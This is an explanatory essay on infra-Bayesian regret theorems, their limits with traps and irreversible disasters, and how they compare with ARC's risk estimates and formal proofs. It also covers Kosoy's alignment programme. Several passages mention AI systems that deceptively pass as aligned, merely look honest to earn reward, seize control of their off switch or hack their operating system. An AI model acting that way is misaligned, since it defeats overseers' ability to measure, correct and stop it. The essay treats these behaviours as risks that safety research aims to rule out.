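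### Guarantees against the worst member of a set

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy traces its main idea to imprecise probability, a theory used mostly by decision theorists and economists. In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

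For example, a hypothesis might be that every odd-numbered bit in an infinite sequence is 0. It makes no prediction about the even-numbered bits, so it corresponds to the set of all distributions in which the odd-numbered bits are 0. Similarly, someone can know that hot stoves burn without having any opinion about tomorrow's weather.

The learner judges an action by the worst distribution the hypothesis allows. Suppose that, under a hypothesis, action A gives a reward of 1 with probability between 60% and 90%, and action B does so with probability between 30% and 100%. The worst-case averages are 0.6 and 0.3, so the benchmark is 0.6 per round, or 6,000 over 10,000 rounds. An adversary, whom infra-Bayesians call Murphy, knows the learner's policy and picks the actual probabilities within those ranges in each round. The regret is how far the learner falls short of 6,000.

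A learner with low regret on every hypothesis earns at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the only true hypothesis in the class guarantees 0.6 per round, a learner that earns 0.6 has no regret, even if A really pays 0.8. But if the class also contains the true hypothesis that A pays between 79% and 81% of the time, the learner has to earn nearly 0.79 per round to have low regret.

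Sets of distributions can also rule out flaws in environments that no hypothesis fully describes. Matolcsi uses a sequence that is 1 at every position not divisible by the square of a prime (4, 9, 25 and so on) and 0 elsewhere. Suppose that the learner incurs a loss of 3 at each 1, whatever it does, and an additional loss of 1 whenever it takes a pointless action. A flawed learner takes the pointless action whenever the observations follow this sequence.

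If the agent's only hypothesis is that anything can happen, the flaw adds no regret. The worst environment shows a 1 every time, for a loss of 3 per round. The special sequence has 1s at about 61% of positions, for a loss of 1.82 per round, or 2.82 with the pointless action. Murphy would never choose this sequence because both losses are below 3.

We can add the hypothesis that positions divisible by 4 or 9 always show 0, with no constraint on the others. Under this hypothesis, at most two-thirds of the positions can show a 1, so a sensible learner loses at most 2 per round. The special sequence fits the hypothesis, and the flawed learner loses 2.82 per round on that sequence. The flawed learner's regret is therefore at least 0.82 per round, so a learner with low regret can't have the flaw.

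### The 2025 regret bounds

Appel and Kosoy proved bounds of this kind for a very general setting. In each round the learner chooses an action *a*, sees an observation *o* and calculates a reward *r*(*a*, *o*) between 0 and 1. A hypothesis *M* gives each action a set *M*(*a*) of distributions over observations. The sets are convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. The environment θ can pick a different distribution from the set each time, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The regret is

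$$\max_{\theta\,\models\,M}\Big(T\,\max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\Big), \qquad f^M(a) = \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}[\,r(a,o)\,]$$

Here θ ranges over all environments consistent with *M*, and *f^M*(*a*) is the worst-case average reward of action *a*.

One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects around it fairly well. Describing the people in the house requires a set of probabilities, and their behaviour may depend on what the robot did earlier.

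Their algorithm predicts the results of actions with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds whenever they conflict with the hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the odds keep contradicting it, its bettor keeps winning on average. Its winnings can't exceed the money in the market, so the odds can't stay wrong for long. With *N* hypotheses and an allowed failure probability of δ, the market's total error is at most ln(2*N*/δ), where the error in one round is at most 1. For a million hypotheses and a δ of 1%, the limit is about 19, however long the learner plays. One more bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward, which keeps the predictions from becoming too optimistic.

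The algorithm then picks the mix of actions that leaves the least regret across the hypotheses that are still hard to tell apart from the market's prediction. Appel and Kosoy define the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much regret must remain when the differences between hypotheses are small. If this coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of those differences, and the predictions are accurate enough, the learner's average regret per round falls towards zero. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can limit the growth of total regret to a power of *T* below 1. The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match. In one case the algorithm's regret grows as *T*^(3/4), while the proven minimum grows only as √*T*.

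This theory improves on the best earlier regret bounds for two problems. The first is a bandit problem whose hypotheses form a space with *Z* dimensions, and the regret bound is now proportional to *Z* instead of *Z*². In the second, the learner plays *T* separate episodes of *H* steps, moving among *S* states with *A* actions available in each, while an adversary influences every move. The new bound is about *H*√(*S*³*AT*), and the earlier one grew as *T*^(2/3).

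The regret bound is large even for a tiny environment. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, it is about 700√*T* after *T* episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. An episode's reward is at most about 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing until the learner has played about 500,000 episodes. After a billion episodes, the regret could still be 2% of the number of episodes. After adjusting for the different reward scales in the two results, the new bound is tighter than the old one only after about 50 million episodes.

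The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether any efficient algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √*T* for this problem. Kosoy acknowledges that, even for ordinary single-distribution hypotheses, efficient algorithms with such bounds exist only for poor hypothesis classes, such as worlds with few states. She expects some class to be both rich enough to be useful and small enough to compute with. Her evidence is deep learning, where fairly simple algorithms solve problems in many fields.

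### A learner confused by good luck

According to *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, Kosoy hopes to find a hypothesis class that isn't extremely broad but still guarantees that the learner won't do "very stupid things" in any environment. Matolcsi thought the general guarantees available in 2023 were "pretty weak", though the theory seemed to him to be moving closer to the problem.

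His main example is a learner that knows hot stoves burn and expects the worst from everything it can't predict. One day several good things happen to it that none of its hypotheses explains. A hostile environment would not produce these good things, so histories like this don't enter the worst case. Nothing the learner does in such histories adds to its regret, so the bound permits it to touch the stove again.

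Matolcsi argues against one possible repair, a hypothesis that everything apart from the stove does at most a certain average amount of harm. If the average is over a fixed number of rounds, a long enough run of bad luck refutes the hypothesis, and the original problem returns. If the average is over the learner's whole life, the theory would also have to admit hypotheses such as "stoves burn you for half your life and then turn things to gold", which the learner could test only by spending half its life touching stoves.

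Kosoy replied that every learner has to explore. She expects that a natural algorithm with such a bound would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made this worthwhile. That seems right for the algorithms she has in mind, but the bound does not imply it.

She also tried a stricter requirement that would rule out touching the stove, then withdrew it because two hypotheses can both be true yet share no best policy. She tentatively concluded that a learner with rich enough hypotheses may have to touch the stove occasionally, since it can never be certain that stoves always burn.

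### One irreversible disaster

A regret bound limits the total loss, so it doesn't distinguish many small losses from a few terrible ones. In the slot-machine example, a regret of 316 allows 316 rounds in which the learner gets 0 when it could have had 1. If 0 stands for a disaster, the theorem allows that many disasters. Making a disaster count a million times as much as an ordinary bad round doesn't help, because the bound grows in proportion to the range of possible rewards. It becomes 316 million, which still allows 316 disasters.

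Many real disasters also can't happen 316 times, because the first one is permanent. Learning theorists call an action with irrevocable consequences a trap. Suppose one of two buttons leads to heaven forever and the other to hell forever. If the hypothesis class allows either arrangement, no learner can have low regret under both.

Most regret theorems avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, a hypothesis allows the same set of outcomes for an action in every round, whatever the learner did before, so no mistake can lower what the hypothesis guarantees later. Kosoy's theorem on infra-Bayesian worlds with hidden states assumes that the learner can always get from any state to any other. Neither condition holds in a world where people can die, because death can't be undone.

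Kosoy has also proved a regret bound without this assumption. In delegative reinforcement learning, as *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes it, the AI system can either act or hand the decision to a person who has the same actions available. The proof assumes that the person never steps into a trap and at least sometimes takes the best action. The system takes only actions that it is fairly confident the person might take, and it asks for help less often as it learns. It therefore depends on the person's judgement to avoid disaster, which is a lot to rely on if the system is meant to do things that people don't understand.

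ARC's estimate is better suited to this problem because it estimates the probability that a catastrophe happens at all, and developers would compute it from the weights before the model acts. A learner with a regret bound has to try at least some of its bad options to find out that they are bad.

### Four kinds of assurance

The table compares infra-Bayesian regret theorems and ARC's planned estimates with two better-known kinds of assurance: the bound from passing *N* sampled tests and formal proof about a network.

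| | Sampling bound | Formal proof | ARC's estimate | Regret theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | one network | one network | one network, with an explanation | a learning algorithm |
| Claim | failure rate is below 3/*N* | a stated property holds | best estimate of the failure rate | total reward is close to a benchmark |
| Worst case over | nothing | usually inputs | weights, in the mainline conjecture | environments that fit a hypothesis |
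| Status | proved, at 95% confidence | proved | estimated | proved |
| Works today for | any network that people can run | small networks and simple properties | wide random networks | small, idealized worlds |
| Main assumption | tests resemble real use | the property is the one that matters | the explanation covers all relevant structure | some hypothesis is true, usually with no traps |
| If the assumption is false | no bound on failures in use | a correct proof of the wrong property | an error of any size | no guarantee |

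A formal proof is the strongest of these where one exists. According to Christiano and colleagues, a proof is meant to give confident conclusions, whereas a heuristic estimate stays open to revision. But the proofs that ARC supported cover only small transformers on simple tasks, and even ambitious plans for proved safety would often provide less than certainty. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) discusses "guaranteed safe AI", a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to design AI systems with built-in quantitative guarantees. Some of these guarantees would be only probabilistic and asymptotic, so they describe the long run and need not hold after any particular amount of experience.

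A proof of the matching sampling principle would also turn ARC's estimates into guarantees, though modest ones. Under the principle, an estimator that uses as much computation as *N* runs can output 0 only if the true failure rate is at most about 1/*N*, so an output of 0 would prove that bound. Passing *N* sampled tests gives nearly the same bound, 3/*N* at 95% confidence.

Even an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ would support a bound of only about 1/*N*. Confidence in 10⁻¹⁸ itself would depend on ARC's expectation that its estimators do much better than sampling on trained networks. The versions of the principle that ARC endorses also hold only on average, over contexts or over the randomness of training, so they guarantee less than the 1/*N* bound about any single model.

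Theorems other than regret theorems also offer real guarantees. The sampling bound is one, and it applies to language models of any size. Wu and colleagues proved others for random networks, although these hold on average over the weights.

Regret theorems add a guarantee that holds even in a hostile environment, but only for learners simple enough to analyse. Kosoy has said that theorists can't prove much even about deep Q-learning, a long-established method that trains a neural network to predict the value of each action, because they understand deep learning so poorly.

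False assumptions are easier to detect with Appel and Kosoy's algorithm than with ARC's estimator. The algorithm discards a hypothesis when the market's accumulated error relative to it exceeds the proven limit. If it discarded every hypothesis in its class, its users would know, with the chosen confidence, that none was true, though they might find out only after the harm. ARC's estimator has no equivalent check for missing structure, such as a hidden cause that links supposedly independent conditions.

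A formal proof needs a specification, ARC's approach needs a catastrophe detector and a regret theorem needs a reward function, so all three depend on someone's definition of what matters. If people reward a system for looking honest, a low-regret learner will reliably look honest but may not be honest. Sampling doesn't need a definition if people judge each output themselves, but then the result depends on their judgement.

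### Theory before protocols

Kosoy argues that nobody can have much confidence in an alignment protocol until there is a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She would prefer to stop as much work on AI capabilities as possible and develop the theory until researchers can propose protocols with high confidence. They would then test the theory in experiments designed to do little damage if it is wrong, go back to the theory if a test fails, and otherwise move on to slightly more ambitious tests.

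She draws a comparison with information theory, which engineers use to design communication systems. She also points to computational complexity theory, where many central conjectures remain unproved but researchers know exactly what they are asking.

Much of her argument is about measurement. Companies that build a system first and check it afterwards need a way to tell whether it is aligned, but a deceptive system would pass as aligned. Even with a promising tool for reading the system's reasoning, they would still need either a theory behind the tool or another reliable measurement to compare it with.

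Kosoy makes this argument about AI companies, not ARC, but it applies to any estimated risk that is too small to check by sampling. ARC can test its estimators on events common enough to sample. For rarer events, it would have to rely on its theory, in which "mechanistic" still has no definition.

The argument for the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) approach is that AI companies already train neural networks, and a theorem about another kind of learner doesn't make those networks safer. ARC's "train and explain" conjecture covers every training algorithm, on average over its random seeds. If it is true, a developer could keep its existing methods, with what ARC calls a "manageable alignment tax". Kosoy doesn't think making language-model agents safer is a viable route to aligned AI, so she would see less value in this.

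Some researchers who respect her work doubt that theorems about worlds without traps will help anyone build a safe agent from a language model. They expect that a practical version of infra-Bayesianism would change the training objective to encourage caution, and that few of the proofs would carry over.

Kosoy hopes to exclude many dangerous behaviours indirectly, by proving a regret bound. For instance, an AI that seized control of its own off switch would score badly, so a proof that it scores well would show that it leaves the switch alone. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* also objects that researchers couldn't use the bound to rule out some failures, because they would have to rule them out before they could prove it. For example, a very capable system will probably plan how to improve its own understanding of the world, and that planning could go wrong.

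A bound on a system's official outputs also does not cover anything the system does by other means, such as hacking the operating system it runs on. Kosoy treats this as a separate problem that her programme has to solve.

She doesn't consider a theorem sufficient either. Her group has its own design for aligned superintelligence, called computational superimitation. She says she hopes to build it only after developing the theory much further and reducing its assumptions to a simple core that fits what is known in physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. The group would also study scaled-down models with interpretability tools derived from the theory. Even then, she would go ahead without stronger evidence only if other projects were about to build unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

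This programme needs a lot of time. In 2025 Kosoy thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained, and she didn't expect any method to make much difference if only two years remained.
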